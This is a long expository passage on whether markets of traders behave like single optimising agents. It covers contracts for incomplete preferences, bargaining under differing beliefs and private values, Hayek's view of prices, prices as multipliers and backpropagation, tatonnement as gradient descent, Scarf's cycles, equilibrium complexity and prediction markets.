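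Under the contract, John gives up his veto over swapping mushroom for anchovy, and in return David gives up his veto over swapping anchovy for pepperoni. Whether this suits them both depends on how often each offer comes. Suppose they are equally likely to start with mushroom or anchovy. They then have a 0.2 chance of being offered anchovy, a 0.4 chance of being offered pepperoni, and a 0.4 chance of getting no offer.

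| | Chance of mushroom | Chance of pepperoni | Chance of anchovy | David's expected utility | John's expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No contract | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 2.2 | 1.7 |
| John always waives his veto, David half the time | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 2.3 | 1.8 |
| Both always waive their vetoes | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 2.2 | 2.0 |

If both men always waive their vetoes, John gets the entire gain, because pepperoni comes up so often that David keeps losing his anchovy. So they toss a coin when they sign, and David gives up his veto only if it lands heads. The chance of anchovy is then the same as without a contract, 0.1 of probability moves from mushroom to pepperoni, and each man gains 0.1. Any other chance of waiving between a quarter and one also leaves both better off, but David prefers a lower chance and John a higher one, so they still have to bargain.

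Wentworth and Lorell think a contract like this is available whenever preferences are what they call strongly incomplete, meaning that the system prefers a second state to a first but doesn't rank a third against either. Here the states are mushroom, pepperoni and anchovy, in that order. The members can start by waiving both vetoes completely. If that makes the third state more common than before, they reduce the waiver that leads into it, and if it makes the third state less common, they reduce the waiver that leads out. At some point the third state is exactly as common as it was before the contract, and the only change is that the second state has replaced the first some of the time.

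If no three states are related like this, the states fall into tiers. The system always prefers a higher tier to a lower one and has no preference within a tier, so numbering the tiers gives a utility function. Wentworth and Lorell conclude that a system either already has a utility function or can do better by making contracts that move it towards having one.

They get this result partly by counting a refusal to swap in either direction as indifference, on the grounds that a tiny trading fee would have the same effect. By that standard, the pizza eater of 2019 had a utility function all along, since his two single-topping pizzas are on the same tier. To show a real gap in his preferences, one would have to add something small to one of the pizzas. If he prefers pepperoni and a penny to pepperoni alone, but won't give up mushroom for either, then no utility function fits his preferences.

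The contract also depends on the traders being far-sighted when they sign and short-sighted afterwards. Wentworth and Lorell concede that this is odd, though it makes sense if a designer or evolution sets the preferences in advance. Far-sighted traders would sometimes accept a pizza neither of them likes. For example, if both men like sausage best and the neighbourhood is full of vegetarians with sausage pizzas, they will want a mushroom pizza to trade. Wentworth and Lorell suggest replacing the utilities with the value of holding each pizza at each moment, including what it might fetch later, but they don't carry this out.

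Whenever the contract changes the result, either John or David loses by it. They get anchovy instead of mushroom, which is worse for John, or pepperoni instead of anchovy, which is worse for David. The contract never replaces mushroom with pepperoni. This doesn't matter to John and David beforehand, since each maximises expected utility and both expectations go up. It matters more for a single person with incomplete preferences, who might say that she has no reason to prefer a gamble that never gives her anything she ranks higher than what she would have got without it. *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences* argues against her, defending the principle that one must prefer a gamble that gives the same chances of outcomes one prefers, even when comparing the results situation by situation doesn't favour it.

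### Whether foresight could replace the contract

The philosopher Elliott Thornley argues that a system can stop losing out without closing its gaps. In *There are no coherence theorems*, he proposed that an agent with gaps should never choose an option worse than one it has already turned down. In reply to Wentworth and Lorell, he added a forward-looking rule: an agent should reject a series of trades if another available series is at least as good by all of the agent's utility functions and better by at least one. It can choose freely among the rest.

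Suppose that John and David have a mushroom pizza, and know that someone will offer them anchovy for it and then pepperoni for the anchovy. If each vetoes any swap that would make things worse for him, they keep the mushroom. Thornley's rule forbids keeping it, because they could get pepperoni, which both prefer. The rule allows them to end up with either pepperoni or anchovy, since neither is better for both men. A system that follows the rule therefore avoids the bad result and still has no preference between anchovy and pepperoni. In *Small amendment arguments*, van Hees, Jitendranath and Luttens (2025) reach the compatible conclusion that the sweetening test can reveal a gap without revealing any problem for rational choice.

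Thornley's rule is a good answer for one person with mixed feelings about pizza, but it is harder for two people to use. When John agrees to swap mushroom for anchovy, he makes himself worse off, and the rule allows David to stop there. John would be sensible to agree only if David had promised to go on. So in a market, following the rule already requires the kind of contract that Soares had in mind.

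Wentworth objected that the rule needs a system to know which trades are coming. When someone offers John and David anchovy, they don't know whether anyone will offer pepperoni later. Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, defines a money-pump argument as one about agents who know in advance what decision problem they are facing, and Wentworth thinks small problems of this kind are a poor model of the world. Thornley answered that knowing the probabilities is enough. If a pepperoni offer will follow with probability *c*, and they would take it, then accepting the anchovy gives John an expected utility of 1 + 2*c*, compared with 2 if he keeps the mushroom. David gains either way. So the rule requires them to accept when *c* is at least a half, and lets them do either when it is less.

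Petersen (2023), in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, turned the idea into theorems. He started from a rule in Bradley (2015), *A Note on Incompleteness, Transitivity and Suzumura Consistency*, which strikes out every option that is worse than another, and then any option exactly as good as one already struck out. Petersen applied this rule to whole plans and added that, among the plans that are still acceptable, the agent must avoid any that was worse than another of them from an earlier point of view. He proved, for choices under both certainty and uncertainty, that an agent who follows the resulting rule, Dynamic Strong Maximality, never accepts a sure loss or passes up a sure gain that it could have foreseen.

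Petersen also asked whether the rule in effect closes the gaps, as successive choices rule out options. He argues that it doesn't when the agent can foresee the possible choices. He proves that unforeseen choices don't close any gaps either, as long as they lead to no new outcomes. If they do lead to new outcomes, some gaps may close, but there is a limit. Suppose the outcomes fall into n groups, and the agent can compare any two outcomes in the same group but never two from different groups. Then its choice will always stay arbitrary among at least n outcomes.

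Wentworth replied that Petersen had moved the problem to the beginning, when the agent picks a plan. From then on, the agent behaves as though it had complete preferences that fit the plan. Petersen compares the agent to a mule that can't rank hay against water. Once the mule sets off towards the hay, anyone can predict where it will end up, but that doesn't show that it prefers hay. Given the same choice tomorrow, it might go for the water.

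*Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017) supports Wentworth on the narrower point. It considers plans carried out for several people, where tossing a coin between plans is allowed. If no other plan would be better for one person without being worse for another, the chosen plan maximises some weighted sum of the people's expected utilities. The pizza contract is an example. If David has a weight of two thirds and John has a weight of one third, mushroom scores 4/3, and pepperoni and anchovy both score 7/3. With the contract in force, the two men act exactly like one person who gives the pizzas those scores and tosses a coin to break the tie.

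Thornley and Petersen mainly want to design an AI system that won't resist being switched off, so it matters to them which options the system would have been content with. An outsider trading with a market has less use for this information. Once the members have settled on a plan that misses no gains, the market behaves like a maximiser for as long as the plan lasts. But the outsider can't work out its utility function beforehand from the members' tastes and holdings, because it depends on a choice they have yet to make. If something happens that the plan doesn't cover, they have to choose again.

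### Traders with different beliefs

So far the traders have agreed about the odds. If they disagree, a contract may be impossible. Suppose John thinks the chance of a pepperoni offer is only 0.1. He would then expect only to break even if David gave up his veto entirely, and to lose if David gave up any less. Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that their argument assumes shared beliefs, and suggest that bets might fix this problem.

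Bets do help, but they change what the traders agree to. In Critch and Russell's main example, a robot is about to divide a cake between Alice and Bob. Each gets a utility of 30 from a whole cake, 20 from half and 0 from none. Neither cares what colour the cake is, but Alice is 90% sure it will be red and Bob is 90% sure it will be green. If the robot always cuts the cake in half, each gets 20. If it gives Alice the whole cake when it is red and Bob the whole cake when it is green, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27, so both prefer the bet.

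A robot that maximises a weighted sum of their utilities with fixed weights will not carry out this bet. It would give Alice the whole red cake only if her weight were at least two thirds, and Bob the whole green cake only if her weight were at most a third. Critch and Russell prove that, at each point, a person's weight must be proportional to their starting weight multiplied by the probability they gave in advance to what the robot has since observed. If Alice and Bob start with equal weights, observing a red cake makes Alice's weight nine times Bob's. The weights stay the same if everyone has the same beliefs, the case covered by a theorem of the economist John Harsanyi.

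This challenges the argument based on the contract that fixed Alice's share at 47%. She and Bob signed it because both thought the coin was fair. If each had felt sure of meeting the visitor, neither would have wanted insurance, and they would have done better to bet. Capable traders who disagree will therefore arrange for wealth to keep moving between them, which is what made the market's behaviour depend on its history.

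One can still describe the result as a single agent, but a peculiar one. Critch and Russell show that the robot's plan is optimal for somebody who believes a hidden coin toss decided at the start whether the world works as Alice thinks or as Bob thinks, and who counts only Alice's utility in the first case and only Bob's in the second. A red cake is evidence for Alice's version. No real trader has these beliefs, and no fixed ranking of cake divisions fits what the robot does. The theorem also assumes that Alice and Bob each know what the other believes and that neither wants to revise their own view as a result. People often do revise their views when an intelligent acquaintance disagrees with them, which leaves them less to bet on. Critch and Russell also point out that the loser has to remain willing to honour the contract after the bet is settled.

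### Traders who keep their values to themselves

Soares's side payments also require traders to know how much compensation is enough. Bob can see how many peppers Alice gives up, but not what they are worth to her, and she has a reason to exaggerate.

Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite showed in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading* (1983) that this problem can prevent worthwhile trades even between perfectly rational traders. They considered a seller and a buyer who each know what the good is worth to themselves but not to the other. If the ranges of possible values overlap, so that neither can be certain that a trade is worthwhile, no arrangement guarantees a trade whenever the buyer values the good more, unless an outsider subsidises it or one of the traders takes part when they would rather walk away.

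Suppose a mushroom is worth $3 to Alice, who owns it, and $5 to Bob. If Alice is to have no reason to overstate her value, the amount she receives can't depend on what she claims. If she is also to sell exactly when Bob values the mushroom more than she does, that amount has to be Bob's value, $5. By the same reasoning, Bob should pay Alice's value, $3, so someone else has to provide the missing $2. Myerson and Satterthwaite proved that subtler arrangements have the same problem. If both values are equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, the best possible arrangement without outside money leads to a trade only when the buyer's value is higher by at least a quarter, and it captures 27/32, or about 84%, of the possible gains.

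The theorem is less damaging to Soares's argument than it first appears. It assumes that traders can't prove what a good is worth to them, which might not be true of AI systems that could inspect each other's workings. It also assumes that traders already know their values when they make the deal. If they can sign before they find out, and can't withdraw afterwards, some contracts capture every gain from trade. Soares's agreements are of this kind, since his traders commit before they see the offers. In a large market for a standard good, no single trader can shift the price much by exaggerating, so the loss is small. But a contract to insure Alice against Bob's good luck isn't a standard good. Alice and Bob each know a great deal about themselves that the other can't check, and they have usually learned much of it before they meet.

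### Existing markets or ideal ones

Soares and Wentworth disagree less by the end of the dialogue. Soares accepts that many of today's optimisers are worse at taking guaranteed gains than at avoiding money pumps. Wentworth says Soares's argument has changed his view somewhat. He also says that the pancreas and the thalamus will never make side deals over ATP, the molecule that carries energy inside cells, and that traders in the world's best financial markets are poorly coordinated too. He still bets that resistance to money pumps describes most people better than a utility function does. Soares doesn't think this has much bearing on very capable AI systems, which his argument was about.

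*Why Not Subagents?* applies the argument to existing markets. Most economists think that few real markets have a representative agent, and Wentworth and Lorell ask them, "why ain't you rich yet?" If a market has strongly incomplete preferences, its members are missing a contract from which they could all expect to gain, and anyone who arranged it could keep part of the gain as a fee. Wentworth and Lorell expect most of the work to be designing contracts whose benefits are obvious to ordinary people, and selling them.

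The contracts are plausibly missing because they would cost more than they are worth. An agreement that kept everybody's share of the wealth fixed would pay a farmer who neglected the peppers as much as one who watered them. Alice could reasonably refuse to insure Bob unless she could watch him work, which is expensive. Making the traders more capable wouldn't be enough to change this, because a more capable Bob would also be better at hiding his idleness. So a market of very capable traders might still lack a utility function if they couldn't monitor one another, and the economists' failure to get rich doesn't show that today's market has one.

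Soares's argument shows only that traders have no reason to leave the market's preferences incomplete if they can foresee the offers they will get, agree on the odds and on what is fair, and hold each other to their promises. How closely any actual market meets those conditions depends on its contracts, its courts and what its members can find out about each other, and neither man's examples settle that question.

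## The view that prices carry out a distributed optimisation

Soares's traders become a single agent by signing contracts, which requires them to know a good deal about one another. According to an older argument in economics, traders need to know much less. Each person attends to prices and her own affairs, and goods still end up roughly where a well-informed planner would have sent them.

Hayek (1945), in *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, made this argument in a dispute about central planning. If a planner had all the facts, finding the best use of a society's resources would be a matter of logic. But nobody has them all, and Hayek thought nobody could collect them. One person knows that a machine is standing idle, another that a ship is about to sail half empty, and these details are lost when a statistician adds them up. The people who know the details therefore have to make the decisions,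 although they know little about anyone else's circumstances.

Hayek used tin to illustrate how prices coordinate people's decisions. If a mine closes or someone finds a new use for tin, its price rises and its users economise. Some switch to other materials, which then become more expensive, so the users of those materials also economise. Hardly anyone involved knows why tin became scarcer. Hayek thought it just conceivable that one mind with all the information would have reached the same result.

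Even that mind, he added, would need something like prices. It would give each scarce resource a number reflecting what a little more of it was worth to the plan. It would then use those numbers to adjust quantities one by one, rather than rework the whole plan whenever a shipment was late.

### Prices as multipliers

Mathematicians call numbers of this kind Lagrange multipliers. When someone maximises a quantity subject to limits, each limit has a multiplier, which is the rate at which the best achievable result would improve if that limit were loosened slightly.

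The example of Alice and Bob shows that market prices are sometimes exactly this. Suppose they own no vegetables, but each has $90 to spend in a shop that stocks 90 peppers and 30 mushrooms. Economists call this a Fisher market, in which buyers have fixed sums of money and no use for it except to spend it. Alice spends $60 on peppers and $30 on mushrooms, and Bob does the reverse. Together they spend $90 on peppers and $90 on mushrooms, so demand matches the shop's stock only when a pepper costs $1 and a mushroom $3. Alice leaves with 60 peppers and 10 mushrooms, and Bob with 30 peppers and 20 mushrooms, the same amounts they had after trading with each other.

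Now give a planner the same stock, no prices, and the task of maximising

60 ln *p*_A + 30 ln *m*_A + 30 ln *p*_B + 60 ln *m*_B.

At the best division, one more pepper must add the same amount to the total whoever gets it, so 60/*p*_A = 30/*p*_B. With 90 peppers, Alice gets 60 and Bob 30, and a further pepper would add 1 to the total. The same reasoning gives Alice 10 mushrooms and Bob 20, and a further mushroom would add 3. The planner's division matches the shop's sales, and the multipliers, 1 for peppers and 3 for mushrooms, equal the shop's prices.

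The planner's task is a small case of the Eisenberg-Gale programme, which maximises the sum of each buyer's budget times the logarithm of her utility. *Tatonnement Beyond Gross Substitutes* (Cheung, Cole and Devanur, 2013) lists the kinds of Fisher market that the programme covers. Broadly, these are markets in which the way buyers divide their spending depends on prices but not on the size of their budgets. Like Negishi's weighted sum, the programme weights buyers in proportion to their money, but here the weights are fixed in advance because the budgets are.

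### The first welfare theorem

Most markets have no such programme with fixed weights. The more general first welfare theorem applies to many of them, but it shows only that no rearrangement of the goods in a competitive equilibrium would make somebody better off and nobody worse off.

The proof uses the earlier market, in which Alice and Bob each start with 45 peppers and 15 mushrooms, each with a basket worth 90 peppers at the equilibrium price of 3 peppers per mushroom. Suppose some other division is better for Alice and no worse for Bob. Alice's new basket must cost more than 90 peppers, or she would have bought it. Bob's must cost at least 90, because if it were cheaper he could have spent the change on something he liked even more. Together the two baskets cost more than 180 peppers. But they contain the same 90 peppers and 30 mushrooms, which are worth exactly 180, so no such division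 exists.

Each step depends on a condition. Alice and Bob must take prices as given, which a monopolist doesn't. There must always be some small change to their baskets that they would prefer, or Bob might have no use for the money left over from buying a cheaper one. They must care only about their own baskets, so the theorem fails if smoke from Alice's grill bothers Bob and nobody can buy or sell clean air. Any firms must maximise profit at the going prices and affect one another only through what they buy and sell. There must also be a market for everything people care about.

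The theorem doesn't cover how a market gets to equilibrium or which efficient outcome it reaches. The conclusion is stronger where people value money equally. Finster, Goldberg and colleagues (2026) describe such markets in *Decentralized Trading Networks*. Each trader's utility is the value of her trades plus the money she receives minus the money she pays, and an equilibrium maximises the total value to all traders. Payments cancel out of the total, so the market has an objective that doesn't depend on how wealth is distributed.

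### A supply chain as backpropagation

Wentworth's 2018 essay *Competitive Markets as Distributed Backprop* compares prices to backpropagation, a calculation used to train neural networks. A network turns an input into an output through a series of steps. Backpropagation finds how much the output would change if a given intermediate quantity changed slightly. It applies the chain rule of calculus from the last step back to the first, multiplying each step's rate of change by the result for the step after it.

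Wentworth's network is a supply chain for plastic boxes. One firm makes ethylene from natural gas, a second makes plastic from the ethylene, and a third moulds the plastic into boxes. He took his formulas from a coding exercise, and they produce a negative number of boxes, so the formulas below are different. The chain starts with 16 units of gas, and the price of a box is 1.

| Firm | What it makes | Extra output from a little more input | Price of its output | Price of its input |
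|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moulder | 6 × ∛8 = 12 boxes from 8 plastic | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Plastic maker | 4 × √4 = 8 plastic from 4 ethylene | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Ethylene maker | √16 = 4 ethylene from 16 gas | 0.125 | 0.5 | 0.0625 |

The moulder buys plastic until a little more would bring in only what it costs. With 8 units, extra plastic yields boxes at a rate of 0.5 per unit, so the price of plastic must be 0.5. The plastic maker faces the same choice about ethylene, and so on back to the gas. Each input price is the output price times the rate at which the firm's output changes with that input, which is the rule for backpropagation. The owner of the gas can therefore tell from its price what a little more gas is worth in boxes, even though she has never heard of the moulder. Direct calculation gives a matching result of 12.06 boxes with 17 units of gas.

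Prices can also guide a firm that is considering a change to its methods. Suppose the plastic maker could improve its process so that the 4 in its formula became 4.1. It would make 0.2 more plastic, worth 0.1 boxes at the going price, and the chain would make about 0.1 more boxes. The improvement is therefore profitable for the firm if it is worthwhile for the whole chain. In a neural network, that 4 would be a weight, and training would adjust it using the same derivative. But the price is reliable only for small changes. If the firm could double its output from the same ethylene, the extra plastic would be worth 4 boxes at the going price, but the chain would make only 3.1 more.

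A derivative doesn't improve anything until someone acts on it. Suppose a heating company will pay 0.1 for a unit of gas, while the ethylene maker pays 0.0625. The owner will sell some gas to the heating company, which makes each remaining unit more valuable to the chain. A unit is worth the same in both uses once the chain is down to about 9.6 units. The chain then makes 11.5 boxes, and the gas that went to heating is worth another 0.64, for a total of 12.14 instead of 12. Backpropagation corresponds to the prices, and people do the optimising when they move the gas.

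The same calculus applies to smooth networks of firms with many suppliers and customers. If every customer places the same value on a little more of a good, that value is its price, and we can calculate prices backwards from consumers to raw materials as before. In any such chain, a firm that adjusts its methods to raise its own profit at current prices provably makes the same adjustments as a programmer who trains the chain as a neural network.

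It is much less clear that markets *learn* like networks, because that depends on how fast and in what proportions firms respond. If suppliers gradually shift their deliveries to the customers who pay best, at a rate that depends on how much better they pay, total welfare never falls. The shares going to each customer then follow the same equation as the probabilities of someone who updates her beliefs on evidence. But calculus doesn't imply that firms behave like this, and the derivation leaves out their budgets. It may also help to think of prices as rewards that the economy pays its members for improving the final result, but the working back has to begin with what consumers want, which the mathematics takes as given.

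### Price adjustment as gradient descent

In 1874 the economist Léon Walras proposed a simple process by which markets might reach the right prices. He called it tâtonnement, French for groping. The price of a good rises when people want more than there is and falls when they want less. In the usual story, an auctioneer announces prices, hears what everyone would buy and sell, and lets nobody trade until the prices are right.

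In Alice and Bob's shop, this process is gradient descent, the standard way to minimise a function by taking steps downhill. Together they spend $90 on mushrooms, so at a price of *q* dollars they want 90/*q*. The function 30*q* − 90 ln *q* has slope 30 − 90/*q*, which is the number of mushrooms in stock minus the number wanted. Raising the price in proportion to the shortage is therefore a step downhill on this function, whose lowest point is at $3.

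Suppose the shop opens at $2 and raises the price by 5 cents for every mushroom it is short. It is 15 short, so the next price is $2.75, followed by $2.89 and $2.95. If it adjusts the price five times as much per mushroom, the price jumps to $5.75, drops to $2.16, and keeps swinging without settling. People who train neural networks have the same trouble when their steps are too large.

Cheung and colleagues characterise the markets in which this works as those with a convex function of the prices whose slope in each price is always supply minus demand. (A convex function curves upwards everywhere, so going downhill can't end in a dip above the lowest point.) When demand is smooth, the effect of mushroom prices on the demand for peppers must equal the effect of pepper prices on the demand for mushrooms. Any small change in prices must also move demand, on balance, in the opposite direction.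 All Eisenberg-Gale markets have such a function. According to *On the Convergence of Tâtonnement for Linear Fisher Markets* (2024), the equivalence also holds when utilities are linear, though demand then jumps and the function has kinks.

Cheung and colleagues also worked out how fast prices converge when goods are complements, which people want together. Earlier proofs had mostly dealt with substitutes. If buyers want goods in fixed proportions, like left and right shoes, cutting the distance from equilibrium to a fraction *ε* takes at most on the order of 1/*ε* rounds. If buyers can vary the proportions somewhat, it takes on the order of log(1/*ε*) rounds, so each extra decimal place of accuracy takes about the same number of rounds.

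Buyers can also adjust their spending themselves, by dividing their money each round in proportion to the utility each purchase gave them in the previous round. With linear utilities, this is gradient descent on a different convex function. *Proportional Response Dynamics in Gross Substitutes Markets* (2025) proves that a generalised version converges in some markets that the Eisenberg-Gale programme doesn't cover.

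### Prices that go round in circles

*Some Examples of Global Instability of the Competitive Equilibrium* (Scarf, 1960) uses an economy of three goods to show that tâtonnement doesn't always reach equilibrium. In a version with everyday goods, Ann owns a unit of bread and wants bread and butter, Ben owns a unit of butter and wants butter and jam, and Cat owns a unit of jam and wants jam and bread. Each wants their two goods in equal amounts. In the only equilibrium, all three goods have the same price.

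Suppose that bread costs $2 and butter and jam cost $1 each. Ann sells her bread for $2 and can afford two thirds of a unit each of bread and butter. Ben can afford half a unit each of butter and jam, and Cat a third of a unit each of jam and bread. Demand for bread is exactly 1 unit, so its price stays the same, even though it is twice as high as the others. Butter is short because Ann is rich, and there is too much jam. So the price of butter rises and the price of jam falls, which makes Ben rich and Cat poor. Later jam will become the most expensive, and then bread again.

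If each price changes in proportion to its own shortage, the product of the three prices and the sum of their squares never change. For prices that start at 2, 1 and 1, the product is 2 and the sum of squares is 6. Three equal prices whose squares add up to 6 would have a product of 2.83, so these prices can never become equal. They circle the equilibrium forever, and Scarf found the same from every other starting point.

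Prices fail to converge in Scarf's economy because people's incomes depend on prices. Cheung and colleagues proved that prices do converge in a Fisher market, where incomes are fixed, even when people want goods in fixed proportions. If Ann, Ben and Cat each had a fixed $1.33, they would want only 0.89 units of bread at the same starting prices, so bread would become cheaper. When they have their own goods to sell instead, a higher bread price makes Ann richer, so she buys more butter, while a higher butter price makes people want less bread. At equilibrium these two effects are equal and opposite, but gradient descent needs them to be the same. In terms of the Eisenberg-Gale programme, the weights change with the prices, so the function that the prices descend keeps changing too.

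This problem can also arise without the imaginary auctioneer. *Global instability in experimental general equilibrium* (2004) reports an experiment in which people traded in Scarf's economy by calling out bids and offers, without waiting for the right prices. Average prices converged when the theory predicted convergence, and orbited in the predicted direction when it predicted orbits. Kumar and Shubik (2004), in *Variations on the Theme of Scarf's Counter-Example*, found that an equilibrium can be unstable under one rule for adjusting prices and stable under another, so whether prices orbit depends on the rule as well as the economy.

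Hugo Sonnenschein, Rolf Mantel and Gérard Debreu proved in the 1970s that economic theory can't exclude such behaviour in general. Their result applies to any continuous rule that gives the shortage or surplus of each good at each set of prices, provided that doubling all prices changes nothing and the total value of the shortages equals that of the surpluses. As long as no price gets too close to zero, there is an economy of perfectly consistent consumers whose total demand follows that rule, and it needs no more consumers than goods. Price adjustment can therefore trace almost any path, including cycles and chaos. The proof chooses consumers' tastes and possessions to fit the rule, so it doesn't show how common such economies are. The work by Grandmont that Kirman describes suggests that a wide variety of tastes makes such economies less likely.

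There is also a limit on how quickly an equilibrium can be found. *Settling the Complexity of Arrow-Debreu Equilibria in Markets with Additively Separable Utilities* (Chen, Dai and colleagues, 2009) shows that finding one is "PPAD-complete" even when traders have simple tastes. In its model, what a trader gets from peppers doesn't depend on her mushrooms, and each extra pepper is worth the same to her up to some number, after which further ones are worth less. PPAD is a class of problems that always have a solution, which can be found by following a trail from a known starting point, though the trail may be astronomically long. Nobody knows a fast method for these problems, and a fast method for a complete one would give a fast method for all of them. The proof also rules out methods that quickly find close approximations at any desired precision, unless every problem in PPAD can be solved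 quickly. Finding an equilibrium with tastes like these is also PPAD-complete in a Fisher market, where budgets are fixed.

If a market of this kind always reached equilibrium quickly, and a computer could imitate its traders, the computer could solve PPAD problems by simulating the market. So unless these problems are much easier than computer scientists think, no simple process of price adjustment reaches equilibrium quickly in every economy. Real economies may be easier than the worst case, just as people routinely train neural networks even though training them is intractable in the worst case.

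### Bargaining without an auctioneer

Buyers and sellers of used cars haggle in pairs, with nobody announcing prices. Lock, Evans and colleagues (2024), in *Decentralized Convergence to Equilibrium Prices in Trading Networks*, asked whether haggling alone can lead to equilibrium. In their model, the buyer and seller in each possible trade both have a standing offer. One trader at a time, chosen at random, treats the other side's offers as prices and works out which trades she would like. She matches the offers for those trades. For the rest, she bids one unit below the seller's offer or asks one unit above the buyer's. The bargaining ends when nobody wants to change an offer, and trades go ahead where the two offers agree.

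Suppose a car is worth 40 to its owner and 60 to a buyer, and the owner asks 70. The buyer bids 69, the owner agrees to 69, the buyer bids 68, and so on until the price is low enough for the buyer to accept. They trade at about 60, so nearly all the gain goes to the owner. If the bargaining had started with a bid of 30, they would have traded at about 40. Either way, the car goes to the person who values it more. It is odd for the buyer to bid 69 for a car worth 60 to him, and he can do so safely only because no deal is final until everyone is satisfied.

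Lock and colleagues proved that this process reaches equilibrium with probability 1 in any network without loops. If traders regard goods as substitutes, it also does so in networks where cutting at most two links can split any part in two. They conjecture that with substitutes it does so in every network. Finster and colleagues have since extended the proof to three links.

The process can fail when items are complements. In one example from Lock and colleagues, a seller can make a first item for 6, a second for 7, or both for 9, while a buyer will pay 8 for the first or 9 for the second but doesn't want both. The offers cycle, and no equilibrium exists. The seller will make the first item alone only if the second sells for no more than 3, the amount it would add to her costs, but at that price the buyer would rather have the second.

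Lock and colleagues also simulated the bargaining, running each set-up 100 times. Traders wanted to buy or sell one item, which they valued at between 1 and 100, and some networks included middlemen. Bargaining always converged, even in networks with loops that no theorem covered, and did so far faster than the sequences of offers in the proof, which can be exponentially long. They then changed some traders' values after the market had settled. When a quarter of traders were directly affected, about half or more had to revise their offers, and the market settled again in less time than it had taken at first. Flint's definition of an optimising system requires this kind of recovery.

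But in this model a trader's utility is the value she places on her goods plus her money, so getting richer doesn't change how much she values each good. This assumption rules out the wealth effect that drives Scarf's cycles, so the results can't show that haggling would overcome it.

Finster and colleagues also studied a version with shared prices. A randomly chosen trader reports what she wants at the current prices. The price of a good then falls a little if she could buy it but doesn't want to, and rises if she could sell it but doesn't want to. They showed that this process is a form of stochastic subgradient descent, and used that to prove that prices approach an approximate equilibrium. Programmers train neural networks in a similar way, using a few examples at each step where this process uses one trader's report. Finster and colleagues haven't settled what happens if all the traders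 report at once.

### The objection that the likeness holds only at equilibrium

Wentworth concedes that his derivation assumes a market in equilibrium. He says a market out of equilibrium is "an unusual variant of gradient descent", but he doesn't prove it. Hayek ended his essay with a related complaint about economists, warning that equilibrium analysis "does not deal with the social process at all" and is only a useful preliminary to studying it.

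The objection is weaker than it looks for the supply chain, because the prices there were correct derivatives even while gas was going to the wrong place. They showed the gas's owner that heating was a better use. For this to hold, the firms had to have adjusted to the prices they faced, but the economy as a whole did not have to be in equilibrium. Similarly, backpropagation gives correct derivatives for a network that is still badly trained.

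Firms take time to adjust, though. If the price of boxes falls by half and each firm renegotiates its purchases once a year, it may be three years before the price of gas reflects the change. Until then, the owner of the gas acts on derivatives that were right for an earlier state of the world. Hayek acknowledged that prices work less well the more rigid they are. He didn't think they had to be perfect, and he was impressed that tens of thousands of strangers "move in the right direction" when tin runs short. But in Scarf's economy, every price moves in the right direction by the standard of its own market, and the economy as a whole gets no closer to equilibrium.

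Another reply is that people don't wait for equilibrium before they trade. If they make only exchanges that benefit everyone involved, later exchanges can't undo the gains from earlier ones. Cassese and Pin (2024), in *Decentralized pure exchange processes on networks*, define a class of such processes and prove that they converge under minimal assumptions, but the final outcome depends on the path. Suppose Alice, who starts with 45 peppers and 15 mushrooms, sells Bob 2.5 mushrooms at a price of 2 before they discover the equilibrium price of 3. Both gain. If they then trade at the new equilibrium price, which is about 3.06, Alice ends up with 58.8 peppers and 9.6 mushrooms instead of 60 and 10. Both outcomes are efficient. The process can still fail in Scarf's economy. If people can only barter in pairs, Ann, Ben and Cat will never trade, because no two of them each want what the other has.

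The economist Lynne Kiesling makes the more basic objection that Hayek's problem was never one of calculation. In *Markets Are Knowledge Ecosystems*, she argues that some of the relevant knowledge doesn't exist until people have to choose. She couldn't say out of the blue what a can of sparkling water is worth to her, but she would know after a five-mile walk on a hot day. Prices also reflect only what people decide to buy or sell, not everything behind the decision. This counts against the view that a market solves a problem whose terms are all fixed at the start. It counts less against the idea that prices carry derivatives, because a calculation can take in new data, and Kiesling stresses that prices give people feedback.

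### How many markets it takes

The welfare theorem requires a market for everything people care about, and people care about when they get things and in what circumstances. An umbrella on a wet day isn't the same good as an umbrella on a dry one. In the standard theory, traders can therefore buy a promise of an umbrella next Tuesday if it rains, and a separate promise of one if it doesn't. In *Duality between Knowledge Centralization and Market Completeness*, a note he calls "seriously underbaked", the statistician Cosma Shalizi points out how many markets this takes. Twenty events that may or may not happen have over a million possible combinations, so 1,000 ordinary goods would need more than a billion prices.

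Trading in a market takes resources, and so does keeping track of its price. Shalizi suggests that markets may replace one planner who would have to know an impossible amount with a huge number of traders who face unbearable transaction costs. He wonders whether one could prove that a society can make do with fewer markets only by centralising knowledge. He adds that an incomplete set of markets might still do better than an ill-informed planner.

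Kenneth Arrow, one of the founders of the standard theory, showed how people could use far fewer markets. For each combination of events, they can trade a security that pays out money if that combination occurs, then buy goods once they know which one has occurred. This reduces a billion markets to about a million for securities and 1,000 for goods. But to know how many of each security to buy, a trader has to foresee what every good will cost in every combination of events. To do that, she would need much of the knowledge about other people that prices were supposed to make unnecessary.

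## The view that a market reasons and prices are its beliefs

An Arrow security pays a fixed sum if a particular event happens and nothing otherwise, so its price looks like a probability. If a contract that pays $1 when it rains on Tuesday sells for 60 cents, the market seems to give rain a 60% chance. Some computer scientists take this literally, treating a list of prices as the beliefs of a single reasoner and trading as the way it learns.

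Part of this view is easy to justify, because prices that leave no arbitrage must satisfy the laws of probability, as Storkey (2011) points out in *Machine Learning Markets*. If a contract on rain costs 60 cents and a contract on no rain costs 30, for example, anyone can buy both for 90 cents and collect $1. But absurd probabilities can satisfy those laws too. A market in which a contract on snow in the Sahara costs 99 cents and a contract on no snow costs 1 cent offers no arbitrage. To call a market a good reasoner, one also has to show that its prices respond sensibly to evidence.

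### How bets combine beliefs

*Learning Performance of Prediction Markets with Kelly Bettors* (Beygelzimer, Langford and Pennock, 2012) describes a market in which each trader bets to maximise the expected logarithm of her wealth, a rule known as Kelly betting. If the price is *m* and she thinks the event has a higher probability *p*, she stakes a fraction (*p* − *m*)/(1 − *m*) of her wealth on it. If *p* is lower than *m*, she stakes a fraction (*m* − *p*)/*m* against it. Supply equals demand when the price is the average of the traders' probabilities, weighted by their wealth.

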